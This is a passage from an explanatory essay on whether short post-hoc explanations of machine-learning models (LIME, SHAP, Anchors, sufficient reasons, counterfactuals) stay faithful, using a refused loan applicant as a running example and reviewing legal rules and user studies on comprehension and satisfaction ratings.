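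Sullivan doubts that leading methods meet the standard of minimal idealisation. In one comparison she cites, even the best method matched the model only about 85% of the time. In another study, researchers built classifiers whose most important feature went undetected by LIME and by SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the elimination test. Her analysis is qualitative, and she accepts that the methods might succeed as another kind of idealisation. Engineers could use several methods together, each covering what the others miss, but they would need a way to weigh conflicting answers. Ordinary users might also find the result confusing.

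A simplification doesn't have to be false at all. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a formal test for when a simple model describes the computation of a more detailed one. One changes something in the detailed model, runs it, and translates the result into the terms of the simple model. Making the corresponding change in the simple model must give the same result:

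translation of (detailed model's result after change *i*) = simple model's result after the translation of *i*

One example is a neural network with 13 variables, for which a circuit with seven variables passes the test. The circuit checks whether the first two inputs match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers agree. Four of the network's units have no counterpart in the circuit, yet the circuit gives exactly the right result for every change the translation covers.

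The lender could simplify in the same way by combining the debt and the missed payment into one factor, her credit record. "You lost 8 points for your postcode and 8 for your credit record" is shorter than the table, but it is true and leaves neither factor out of the total. The example shows that a simplified explanation can be accurate, though a large model may have no summary this neat.

### Holding machines to a higher standard

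Another defence of imperfect explanations is that people give them too. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study in which 52 passers-by in a shop judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but participants chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected their choice when asked directly.

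Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what caused their choices, so they give causes that seem plausible. These reports can still be correct if the plausible cause is the real one. The study shows that people can miss a cause completely, but it doesn't show how often this happens when they decide something carefully, such as whether to approve a loan or what sentence to give in court.

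Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of AI apply a double standard. We accept a judge's stated reasons without asking what happened in the judge's brain. By the same standard, an AI system should have to give the kind of reasons people give, but not an account of its inner workings.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) reply in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* that a double standard is justified in some situations, and they discuss the implications for automated transport. Driving illustrates their conclusion well. When a driver says she braked because she saw a child, we can assume that she sees much as we do. If a car brakes because a shadow triggered its child detector, the explanation "it detected a child" sounds similar but hides the fault that engineers need to fix.

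A higher standard is also more achievable for machines. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can often record and alter anything inside an artificial network, limited only by computing power. Researchers don't have this access to a human loan officer's brain. One model may also decide thousands of loan applications with the same weights, so a misleading explanation of it can mislead thousands of people.

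Holding people and AI models to the same standard still wouldn't excuse the lender. People don't normally ask a loan officer to explain a decision in terms of brain activity, but they do object if the officer refuses an application largely because of a postcode and says the reason was a missed payment. Nisbett and Wilson's result is a reason to check human explanations more carefully, but it doesn't justify accepting equally unreliable ones from machines.

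### What both sides could accept

Critics and defenders of simplified explanations could agree on several requirements. An explanation should be true of the model, or false only in ways that don't affect the output. Whoever gives it should choose its content based on what affected the model's output, and only then adapt the wording to the user. They should also say which cases it covers and whether it gives a reason for the output or advice to the user. They shouldn't leave out anything that would change the user's decision.

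That last condition is partly measurable. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures an explanation's value by how much it could improve a person's decision, and reanalyses two studies in which an AI system helped people classify texts. In the first, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. The explanations offered information they lacked, and all three kinds improved their decisions. In the second, people judged whether a text was favourable. Most kinds of explanation added little to what people could already do unaided, so the method would have correctly predicted that they wouldn't help.

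Those tasks each had one decision and a known right answer, but the loan applicant could improve her finances, contest the refusal or try another lender. Omitting the postcode may not matter if she only wants to plan how to reapply to this lender, but it matters a great deal if she is deciding whether to contest the refusal. So the lender can't apply the condition without knowing which decisions she might face.

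Nobody can know that an omission is harmless without knowing what was omitted. That is easy to check when there are four factors, but may be impossible for a model with billions of parameters, and the two sides still disagree about such models. Rudin would not use one for high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model does as well. A defender of idealisation can answer that scientists also often lack a complete account to compare their models with, and that they rely on models whose predictions keep succeeding.

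Researchers also disagree about whether faithfulness should be the main standard. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) contrasts the view that a good explanation reflects the causes inside a model with the view that an explanation's worth depends on how people interpret it in their own situation. It finds that explanations built for only one of these aims do poorly on the other. On the second view, the lender's story has some value because the applicant can understand and use it. Jacovi and Goldberg would object that she asked why the lender refused her, and the story doesn't give the reason.

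## What do post-hoc methods lose when they are made short?

Most post-hoc methods offer some way to keep an explanation short, such as a limit on how many inputs it may name. Whoever sets that limit also decides how much of the model the explanation will miss. For example, a lender that used software to explain its refusals could leave out the postcode just by lowering that limit.

Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a trade-off between how simple an approximation of a model is, how accurate it is, and how many cases it covers. A simpler explanation therefore has to either contain more errors or cover fewer cases. LIME produces simple explanations at the expense of accuracy, while Anchors, a later method by the LIME researchers, limits the cases each explanation covers.

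### Limiting the number of features

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain a single output. It looks for a simple model that behaves like the complicated one for inputs close to the one in question:

explanation of *x* = the *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the input, and *g* is a candidate explanation, usually a weighted sum of a few features. *L* measures how badly *g* approximates *f*, and π gives more weight to errors on inputs close to *x*. Ω is a penalty for complexity.

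To explain a text classifier's output, LIME makes many copies of the text with random words missing and runs the classifier on each. *L* is then a sum over these copies *z*:

*L* = Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty, Ω, to infinity for any explanation longer than *K* words, so LIME can never return one, even if it would be more accurate. They used the same *K* throughout and left the choice of *K* to future work, suggesting that it could be as large as the user can handle, which means it depends on the reader and not on how many words the model used.

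The loan example shows what *K* does. Suppose LIME either keeps each of the applicant's four factors or replaces it with the average. That gives 16 versions of her application. If they all count equally, these are the best explanations of her score of −6:

| *K* | Best weighted sum | Score it gives her | Average squared error over the 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 − 8 (postcode) | −2.5 | 8.75 |
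| 2 | 8 − 8 (postcode) − 5 (debt) | −5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 9.5 − 8 (postcode) − 5 (debt) − 3 (missed payment) | −6.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 9 − 8 (postcode) − 5 (debt) − 3 (missed payment) + 1 (income) | −6 | 0 |

Even the shortest explanation includes the factor that loses her the most points and correctly shows that the lender will refuse her. But it starts from 5.5 points instead of 9, because the starting figure includes the average effect of the three missing factors. Anyone who read it would conclude that her postcode is enough to get an application refused, when an otherwise average applicant with that postcode scores +1 and gets the loan.

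The lender's model is a weighted sum, so LIME can describe it perfectly with four features. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. They suggest estimating the error and showing it to the user, so that people would at least know when a short explanation is poor.

A short list can still be very informative. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on new messages from the same collection. LIME's explanation of one prediction included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The short list was enough to show that the classifier would fail on messages from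 outside this collection, even without the complete list of weights.

### Cutting a list of contributions

Shapley values start from a complete list. The idea comes from game theory, where it is a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use it to divide the difference between a model's average output and its output for one input. Imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time and noting how much each changes the expected output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order:

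φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)]

*M* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that doesn't contain feature *i*. *f*(*S*) is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The first bracket is the fraction of feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

For a weighted sum of independent features, the order in which features are added makes no difference, and each Shapley value is weight × (value − average). The applicant's points are therefore already Shapley values. They also have what Lundberg and Lee call *local accuracy*, meaning that the average output plus the contributions equals the actual output: 9 − 8 − 5 − 3 + 1 = −6.

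Order does matter when factors interact. In the variant where debt and a missed payment subtract nothing separately but 8 points together, whichever factor is added second gets −8 and the other gets 0. Averaging over both orders gives each factor −4, so the values add up correctly and don't count the same loss twice. But even with a complete list of Shapley values, a reader who sees "debt: −4" can't tell that the debt would have been harmless by itself.

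Lundberg and Lee prove that LIME's formula gives Shapley values only if the complexity penalty is zero. So the theory gives no reason to stop at three features or at ten. A model with hundreds of inputs may have hundreds of contributions, so somebody has to decide how many to show.

The obvious way to shorten the list is to show only the largest contributions. Ignoring signs, the applicant's contributions total 17 points. The postcode accounts for 8 of them (47%), and the postcode and debt together account for 13 (76%). But the shortened list no longer adds up to the model's score. With the postcode alone, the score would be 9 − 8 = +1, which is an approval. With the debt as well, it would be −4, which at least gives the right decision.

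The share isn't a dependable guide either. The lender's misleading story about debt and a missed payment covers 47% of the points, the same share as the postcode. A line reading "all other factors" would restore the correct total and add little length, but the reader still wouldn't know what those factors were.

*Explainability Fact Sheets* notes that a fixed list may also leave out the feature the user is interested in. If the applicant wants to know whether her missed payment counted against her, a list of two other factors won't tell her.

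The top factors also depend on the comparison, as they did when the applicant compared herself with her neighbour. DeepLIFT, another attribution method that Lundberg and Lee discuss, measures contributions from a reference input that the user chooses. With the neighbour as the reference, the contributions are −5 for debt, −3 for the missed payment, and 0 for everything else. This list is as complete as the original one. But cutting each list to two factors leaves postcode and debt in the original list, and debt and the missed payment in the new one. Cutting each to one factor leaves postcode in the original and debt in the new one.

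Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They found that popular methods often disagree about the same prediction, and that practitioners often resolve the conflict with ad hoc rules of thumb. One of their measures is the fraction of the top *k* features that two explanations share, which for the loan is 0 for *k* = 1 and 1/2 for *k* = 2. Further testing could not show which of the loan lists is right, because each is a correct answer to a different question, and the short versions leave out those questions.

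### Adding conditions to a rule

People can also misapply a short list of weights to other cases. If LIME indicates that "not" made a classifier favour the review "This movie is not bad", a reader might expect "not" to help other reviews, including ones that call a film "not good". *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposes explaining outputs with rules that specify when they apply. For this review, the rule is that if the text contains both "not" and "bad", the classifier will almost always answer "positive".

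They judge a rule by two probabilities. Both concern random variations *z* of the original input *x*:

precision = probability that *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), given that *z* satisfies the rule

coverage = probability that *z* satisfies the rule

A rule counts as an anchor if its precision reaches a chosen threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. If several rules qualify, they prefer the one with the highest coverage. For the refused applicant, again using the 16 versions of her application, some possible rules are:

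| The rule applies to versions with her... | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| (no conditions) | 100% | 37.5% |
| Postcode | 50% | 75% |
| Postcode and debt | 25% | 100% |
| Postcode, debt and missed payment | 12.5% | 100% |
| Debt and missed payment | 25% | 50% |

Each extra condition halves the coverage. Precision rises from 37.5% to 75% and then to 100%, so adding the missed payment after that can't improve it. Extra conditions don't always raise precision. The lender's story, turned into a rule about debt and missed payments, has two conditions but predicts the outcome no better than a coin toss, because the outcome still depends entirely on the postcode.

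To find an anchor, the software starts with no conditions, adds the one that seems to raise precision most, and repeats this until precision very likely meets the threshold. For the applicant, it would choose the postcode first and then either the debt or the missed payment, since either one brings precision to 100%. If the threshold were lowered to 75%, it would stop at the postcode.

Unlike LIME with a fixed *K*, Anchors lets explanation length vary by case. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on a model that predicts which Lending Club loans will go bad. For one borrower, a credit score of 649 or less was enough to anchor a prediction of "bad loan". For another, the anchor for "good loan" required both a credit score between 649 and 699 and a loan of between $5,400 and $10,000. They note that cases close to the decision boundary may need even longer rules. A uniform length limit would therefore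 disadvantage borderline applicants most, and for them a small correction might have changed the decision.

Sometimes the shortest rule is the most revealing. Ribeiro and colleagues showed an AI system a photograph of a dog and asked, "What animal is featured in this picture?" It correctly answered "dog". The anchor for that answer was the single word "What", and the system also answered "dog" when asked, "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

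### Sufficient reasons

Someone checking a safety-critical system may not be satisfied with a precision of 95%. Researchers in formal explainability look for a *sufficient reason*, a set of inputs whose values fix the output no matter what values the other inputs take. They usually want the smallest such set, so these explanations are as short as they can be without allowing exceptions.

Sufficient reasons can still be long, because a single unusual case can force another input into the set. The applicant's postcode and debt guaranteed refusal in all the versions above, where her income was either its actual value or the average. Now suppose that an exceptionally high income could add 10 points. Someone with her postcode, debt and missed payment would then score 9 − 8 − 5 − 3 + 10 = +3 and get the loan. Every sufficient reason for her refusal must now include her income, even though it counted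 in her favour. The smallest ones have three factors: her postcode, her income, and either the debt or the missed payment.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, give a similar example in which a strict sufficient reason for an applicant's approval might need six conditions, covering account age, citizenship, income, debt, credit history and employment. They cite psychological research suggesting that people can hold about seven pieces of information in short-term memory but can work with only four or five that interact.

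The usual remedy is to let the explanation fail occasionally. One sets a maximum size *k* and looks for the set *S* of at most *k* inputs with the lowest error:

error = probability that *f*(*z*) ≠ *f*(*x*), given that *z* matches *x* on *S*

This error is 1 minus the precision of an anchor. In the example by Koriche and colleagues, a limit of two conditions might leave only income and debt, with a hypothetical error of 2%. Similarly, if 2% of people with the refused applicant's postcode and debt had an income worth 4 points or more, naming those two factors would be wrong for at most 2% of them. The relaxation gives up the guarantee, and an auditor looking for the rare input that makes a system misbehave would want to know about the cases it ignores.

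A bare list of inputs also doesn't show whether each one raised or lowered the output. Koriche and colleagues imagine a borrower who is offered an interest rate of 8%, and an explanation that names the borrower's debt and credit history. Their method would add that low debt took 3 percentage points off the rate, while a short credit history added 11. This makes the explanation much more useful, even though it names the same two factors.

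In practice, the shortest sufficient reason may be unknown. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that finding one for a neural network is NP-complete or harder, depending on how the remaining inputs may vary. This means, roughly, that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Even getting reasonably close to the smallest size is hard in the worst case. Software for large models therefore relies on shortcuts and may return a set of inputs that is larger than necessary or not quite sufficient.

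### What brevity costs in experiments

Bassan and colleagues compared several methods that select pixels to explain an image classifier's output. They kept the selected pixels fixed, made small changes to the others designed to change the output, and counted how often it stayed the same. SIS, Anchors and gradient search are post-hoc methods. SST, the researchers' own method, trains a network to produce an explanation together with its answer.

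| Method | Photographs: part of image kept | Photographs: output survives | Handwritten digits: part of image kept | Handwritten digits: output survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | 0.15% | 77.3% | 2.35% | 98.1% |
| SST | 0.46% | 80.9% | 1.42% | 99.3% |
| Anchors | 20.3% | 88.9% | 8.98% | 97.5% |
| Gradient search | 79.0% | 90.9% | 40.4% | 97.6% |

For photographs, longer explanations were more faithful, but keeping about 500 times as much of the image raised the success rate by only 14 percentage points or less. For handwritten digits, the shortest explanations were the most faithful. Brevity may not reduce faithfulness when a task is simple enough, or when designers train a model to be explained briefly. However, SST explains a differently trained network, which was 4.7% less accurate on the photographs.

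The price also depends on how one measures it. For film reviews, a version of Anchors kept about 1% of the words on average, while SIS kept about 23%. When Bassan and colleagues replaced the other words at random, the two did equally well, and the classifier's verdict survived about 89% of the time. When they replaced the other words with a blank marker, the verdict survived 98% of the time for SIS and only 23% of the time for Anchors. So the shorter explanations were either just as faithful or far less faithful, depending on what took the place of the missing words. (Anchors also ran out of time on 12% of the reviews.)

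Researchers commonly use feature attributions to choose a short selection of inputs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* notes that the faithfulness measures for the selection and for the longer list of attributions disagree, so the two won't necessarily have the same score.

Koriche and colleagues tested LIME with a limit of five features on neural networks trained on 16 datasets, using ten cases from each. In all 160 cases, LIME's weighted sum differed from the network's output for the case it was explaining. Some gaps were tiny, but in 7 of the 80 cases where the network chose between two answers, coded as −1 and +1, the gap was larger than 1.

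They then compared LIME with their own two methods, whose explanations must match the network on the case being explained. On data from COMPAS, LIME's explanations matched the network slightly better on average across similar inputs, with an error of 0.095 versus about 0.106, but did worse on the inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent to the original case. With LIME, the network gave a different answer on 13.7% of those inputs, compared with 5.7% and 7.0% for the new methods, although the results varied widely from case to case. LIME was worse on this measure on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. A short explanation can therefore match the network well on average but poorly on the inputs where its reader will rely on it.

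Koriche and colleagues also varied the limit from one feature to eight on four datasets. As the limit rose, the error of their own methods fell throughout, but LIME's didn't always fall. On COMPAS, LIME's error at eight features was about four times that of one of the new methods. The researchers were testing their own methods and ran LIME with its default settings, but the results suggest that a longer explanation is more faithful only if the method uses the extra features well.

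When language models explain themselves, there is also a trade-off between conciseness and comprehensiveness. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) studied it in 75 models in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, and proposed a measure that accounts for explanations with different levels of detail.

### Choosing a counterfactual

Counterfactual explanations seem to avoid the problem, because each one can be short and exactly true. The difficulty is that there are so many. The refused applicant needs 6 more points, and all of these statements are correct:

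- She would have got the loan with an average postcode.
- She would have got it with no missed payment and enough less debt to recover 3 of the 5 points it cost her.
- She would have got it with average debt and an income worth one more point.
- She would have got it with an income worth six more points.

Partial changes to debt and income provide endless further combinations, more than anyone wants to read, so somebody has to choose which to show. A lender that prefers the fewest changes would pick the postcode or the large rise in income. A lender that keeps only the changes an applicant can realistically make would discard the postcode, since she may not be able to move, and probably the large rise in income too. That would leave advice about debt, the missed payment and a slightly better income. The advice would be true, but she would not learn from it that the lender takes points off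 for where people live.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that explanations that highlight a few features are useful only under assumptions that are easy to overlook. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Another is that the model will stay the same, because advice to a loan applicant may be useless if the lender has replaced the model by the time she reapplies. The three also warn that choosing which features to highlight could give decision-makers unchecked power over the people they decide about.

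### When the law wants both

In the United States, lenders can't offer advice in place of reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles people who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons, and telling them that they didn't reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, but according to the official commentary on the regulation, giving more than four is unlikely to help.

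The limit of four would not harm the loan applicant, because she has only three losses, but the choice of comparison could. For scoring systems, the commentary accepts more than one way to select the principal reasons. A lender may pick the factors on which she fell furthest below the average for all applicants, which would put her postcode first. Or it may compare her with applicants who only just passed. Many of those might share her postcode, and if they all did, it would drop off the list and the lender would cite her debt and missed payment.

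The European Union's Court of Justice faced a similar conflict in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that EU data protection law entitles the customer to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. That would be a counterfactual explanation, and the lender could still give the loan applicant one that doesn't mention her postcode.

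## Do people learn more about a model from a short explanation or a full one?

Legal rules that favour short explanations are based on the assumption that people take in less when they have more to read. Researchers have tested this by varying how much of the truth about a system they tell people and checking what those people understood. People use short explanations faster, and when they can see a model's formula, they predict its outputs better if the formula is short. But when one group of researchers gave people partial or full explanations of the same system, those who got the most complete and accurate explanation described the system best.

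### One music recommender, four explanations

Kulesza and colleagues built a working music recommender and explained it to 17 people with no background in computer science. Each participant named five artists for a playlist. The software found the 15 users with the most similar taste among about 200,000 on the music site Last.fm, and took 20 more artists from them. It then chose songs with a bagged ensemble of 100 decision trees, which each learned from a different random sample of songs and then voted. The trees used features such as tempo, loudness and energy.

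The researchers varied the soundness of the sheet that explained why the system had picked a song. The most sound version showed a few of the trees that had voted. For a less sound version, the researchers trained a single tree to imitate the ensemble and explained that tree instead. For the least sound version, they trained a stump, a tree that uses only one feature. They varied completeness by showing 5, 10 or 15 of the similar listeners, and by including or leaving out the system's certainty and a flowchart of the whole process. Everyone received a full list of the song features the system could use.

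| Version | Explanation of the song | Similar listeners shown | Certainty | Flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and full | Trees from the ensemble | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| True but partial | Trees from the ensemble | 5 | No | No |
| Simplified but full | One-feature stump | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| In between | One derived tree | 10 | Yes | No |

Participants listened to up to eight songs. After each one, a researcher asked why they thought the system had recommended it, and at the end they filled in a questionnaire. The researchers scored each participant's mental model, or idea of how the recommender worked, by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

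People with the true and full version took three of the top four scores, and most of the in-between group scored near the bottom. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the true and full version to overload people and the in-between version to work best. In the questionnaire, only people with the true and full version correctly described how the system chose songs. This is partly because the scoring counted a single path through one tree as a wrong description, so anyone in the in-between group who believed their sheet could lose marks for it.

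The fuller versions also seemed more worth the effort. The researchers asked participants how demanding and frustrating the explanations were, and whether learning about the system was worth the time. The simplified but full version scored best on benefits relative to effort and frustration, more than three times as high as either of the less complete versions. But it also received the three lowest trust ratings, while participants trusted the true and full version most. One participant given the simplified version couldn't understand why the sheet kept citing loudness and nothing else. People with this version correctly suspected that it was inaccurate, but they also doubted that it was complete, even though it was.

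Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness. They recommend explanations with both, but would reduce soundness first if users won't make the effort. Their evidence for this order is weak. For example, they found that fewer people understood how the system chose artists as soundness increased, but everyone in the low-soundness group had the flowchart, while half of the high-soundness group did not. Comparing versions that differ in only one respect is fairer. The true and full version produced better mental models than both the true but partial version, which was equally sound, and the simplified but full version, which was equally complete by the researchers' measure. So both qualities seem to help.

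The groups had only four or five people each. By chance alone, one of the four groups would take at least three of the top four places about 12% of the time. A qualitative study of this size can't show how large an effect is or whether it holds for other systems. It is better evidence of how people misunderstand a system. At some point, every participant assumed that the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they could see the list of features.

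Later research hasn't settled how much soundness matters. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that experiments with incorrect explanations have mostly measured how accurately people and AI systems work together, which may reflect trust rather than understanding. It also describes an experiment in which people learned from images that highlighted what a model had used, then predicted the model's outputs. On some datasets, more correct explanations were associated with worse understanding, possibly because they were also more complicated.

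### What length costs the reader

Larger experiments show that long explanations slow people down. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems*, people checked the recommendations of an imaginary system that chose meals or medicines for aliens, so nobody had prior knowledge of the subject. The explanation was a list of 2, 6 or 10 rules, and participants had to decide whether a recommendation followed from it. Each extra line added between three and four seconds to their response time and lowered their rating of the explanation by just under 0.2 points out of 10, but accuracy fell only slightly.

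*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) also asked participants to predict a recommendation from the rules, and to say whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether a recommendation was right. An extra line of explanation now added only about a second to the time people took to answer. People found longer explanations harder to use, but length had no clear effect on their accuracy. The type of task had a larger effect than length. People took roughly 14 to 21 seconds longer on the questions about a changed fact than on the predictions, and got them wrong more often. A refused loan applicant asks this kind of question when she wonders what would have happened without her missed payment.

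In Lage and colleagues' experiments, new concepts slowed readers more than extra lines did, and each additional concept added about six seconds. People were faster when the rules spelled out a concept's meaning than when the concept was defined once and then referred to by name. So if a lender merges debt and missed payments into a single "credit record", the explanation will be shorter but not necessarily quicker to understand.

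Participants in both studies could look at the rules the whole time. The researchers told them to put accuracy before speed and excluded people who did badly on the practice questions, so it isn't surprising that length affected speed more than accuracy. Every list was complete, and the longer ones described more complicated systems. The experiments therefore measure how much work it takes to use a longer explanation, but they can't show what people fail to learn when an explanation leaves out some of the rules.

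### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people could predict a model's output. Most of the 1,250 participants worked with a model that estimated apartment prices in New York. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its estimates. After looking at ten examples, they guessed its estimates for new apartments.

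People who saw the two-feature formula guessed best. Those who saw the eight-feature formula guessed worst, and would have done better without one. The same thing happened when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the national average. They suspect information overload.

The two-feature formula was a complete description of a smaller model, not a shortened explanation of the larger one, so this result is weaker evidence for short explanations than it looks. The design still gives some idea of how well the formula would have worked as a summary of the larger model. The researchers gave bathrooms and floor area the same weights in both models, and for the ordinary cases they chose apartments where the two estimates agreed to the nearest $100,000. Someone who applied the short formula to the larger model would therefore have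 predicted those cases well. But the models disagreed about an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, so the short formula would have given the wrong answer there.

Seeing a formula also made people worse at catching mistakes. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms by a wide margin. All the participants who had a model overestimated the apartment's price, but those who could see the formula corrected the model's estimate less than those who couldn't. This difference almost disappeared in a later experiment when the researchers added a note pointing out the odd layout, so for this task one relevant warning was more useful than the complete formula.

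### What people read into the gaps

An incomplete explanation does more harm if its reader fills the gaps with guesses. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this with 200 people and two models that predicted the risk of chronic disease. The models were simple enough for every explanation to be perfectly faithful, so any misunderstanding came from the reader. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

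- a bar chart of how important each factor was overall
- a chart of how the prediction changed with two of the factors
- a counterfactual, such as "Had your Glucose been 150 and BMI been 30", the prediction would have been low risk
- the model itself, as a formula or a decision tree

For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it confirmed or contradicted, and another that it gave no way of checking. The correct answer to the second was "cannot infer". On the first kind of statement, 85% were right with the two-factor chart, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. Showing people the whole model therefore didn't guarantee that they would understand it. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning.

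People did much worse at recognising what an explanation hadn't told them. Only 39% answered correctly for the counterfactual explanation, and scores for the other three explanations were significantly lower. People who wrongly drew a conclusion were also more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't draw one. The two charts were the easiest to understand but also misled people the most.

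For example, someone reading the counterfactual could easily make the mistake of assuming that the two factors it mentioned were the most important ones. The loan applicant could easily make the same mistake if the lender's counterfactual mentioned only her debt and missed payment. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes adding complementary explanations to prevent such misreadings.

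A little more detail can help people understand a model. Xuan and colleagues cite work by Bove and colleagues in which several counterfactuals improved people's understanding. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactuals that give a range of values instead of a single one. People who saw ranges understood the model significantly better than people who saw no explanation, while single values had no significant effect. This doesn't show that ranges work better than single values, because two similar effects can fall on either side of the significance threshold. The explanations did little to help people reproduce the AI's decisions on their own.

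### The illusion of explanatory depth

People may not notice how little they have learned. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people think they understand how everyday devices work until they have to explain them, and called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations of AI. They asked 107 crowd workers to imagine lending money through an online platform, where a model of 100 decision trees predicted each borrower's risk of default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests at a time, shaded to show how much each feature had raised or lowered the predicted risk, according to SHAP. The shading left out effects under one percentage point.

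The crowd workers rated their own understanding of the model on a scale from 1 to 7 at several stages:

| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 4.61 |
| After predicting its outputs in a test | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

On average, participants got 2.66 of the 8 test questions right, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The explanations had made them feel they understood the model better, but by the end they rated their understanding lower than before they saw any explanation.

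Disappointment at a poor score may explain some of that drop. But Chromik and colleagues also ran the study with 40 people under supervision, and their average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.95 when they had to write down how the model worked, before they took any test. They spent longer writing than the crowd workers did, which may be why the writing made them doubt themselves.

Chromik and colleagues didn't compare short explanations with fuller ones, so their study can't show that brevity caused the illusion of understanding. They suggest that SHAP explanations might encourage it because the numbers don't show how features interact. A user who has seen the numbers for a few borrowers may therefore wrongly think they can predict the model's output for others.

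Cheng and colleagues found nearly the reverse with a fuller explanation. People who could see the inner workings of a university admissions algorithm did better on an objective test of how well they understood it, but they didn't feel that they understood it better. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have contained too much information.

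## Do satisfaction and trust ratings detect unfaithful explanations?

Researchers often judge an explanation by asking users how satisfied they are with it or how much they trust the system. These ratings can show that an explanation is confusing or senseless, but there is little evidence that they can show when a plausible explanation is false. People can feel that they understand a model and still be unable to predict what it will do.

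### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues define *explanation satisfaction* as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system explained to them. To measure it, they drafted nine statements for users to agree or disagree with. Five are about the explanation itself: whether the user understands it, and whether it is satisfying, has enough detail, contains irrelevant details, and "seems complete". The other four are about its use: whether it shows the user how to use the system, serves the user's goals, shows how accurate the system is, and helps the user judge when to trust it.

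Hoffman and colleagues showed the draft to 35 practitioners at a meeting of XAI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The practitioners marked each statement as essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Many found the one about irrelevant details confusing, but they rated the other eight as essential or useful. The scale also had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. This statistic measures how consistently people answer a set of *k* related questions, and 1 is the highest possible value:

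alpha = [*k* / (*k* − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the variances of the single answers) / (variance of the total score)]

Alpha is calculated only from people's answers. Someone who believes a false explanation will probably agree that it is clear, detailed and complete, and these consistent answers raise alpha. So a high alpha suggests that the statements measure the same feeling, but not that the feeling is justified.

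Hoffman and colleagues then checked whether the scale could tell good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers at their institute rated explanations of familiar technology, such as how cruise control works. Experts wrote the good versions. The researchers wrote the bad ones, which were sparse, included irrelevant details and made some false statements. The good versions scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that the paper calls marginally significant (p < .08). (The paper prints an F statistic of .455, which would give a p-value of about 0.5. A value of 4.55 would fit, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place.)

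Even with more raters, this test couldn't show that the scale detects falsehood, because the bad versions had several faults at once. The raters may have disliked these versions for being sparse or rambling, without noticing the errors. They were also more likely to notice errors than most AI users are, since many people know roughly how cruise control works.

### What a rater can't see

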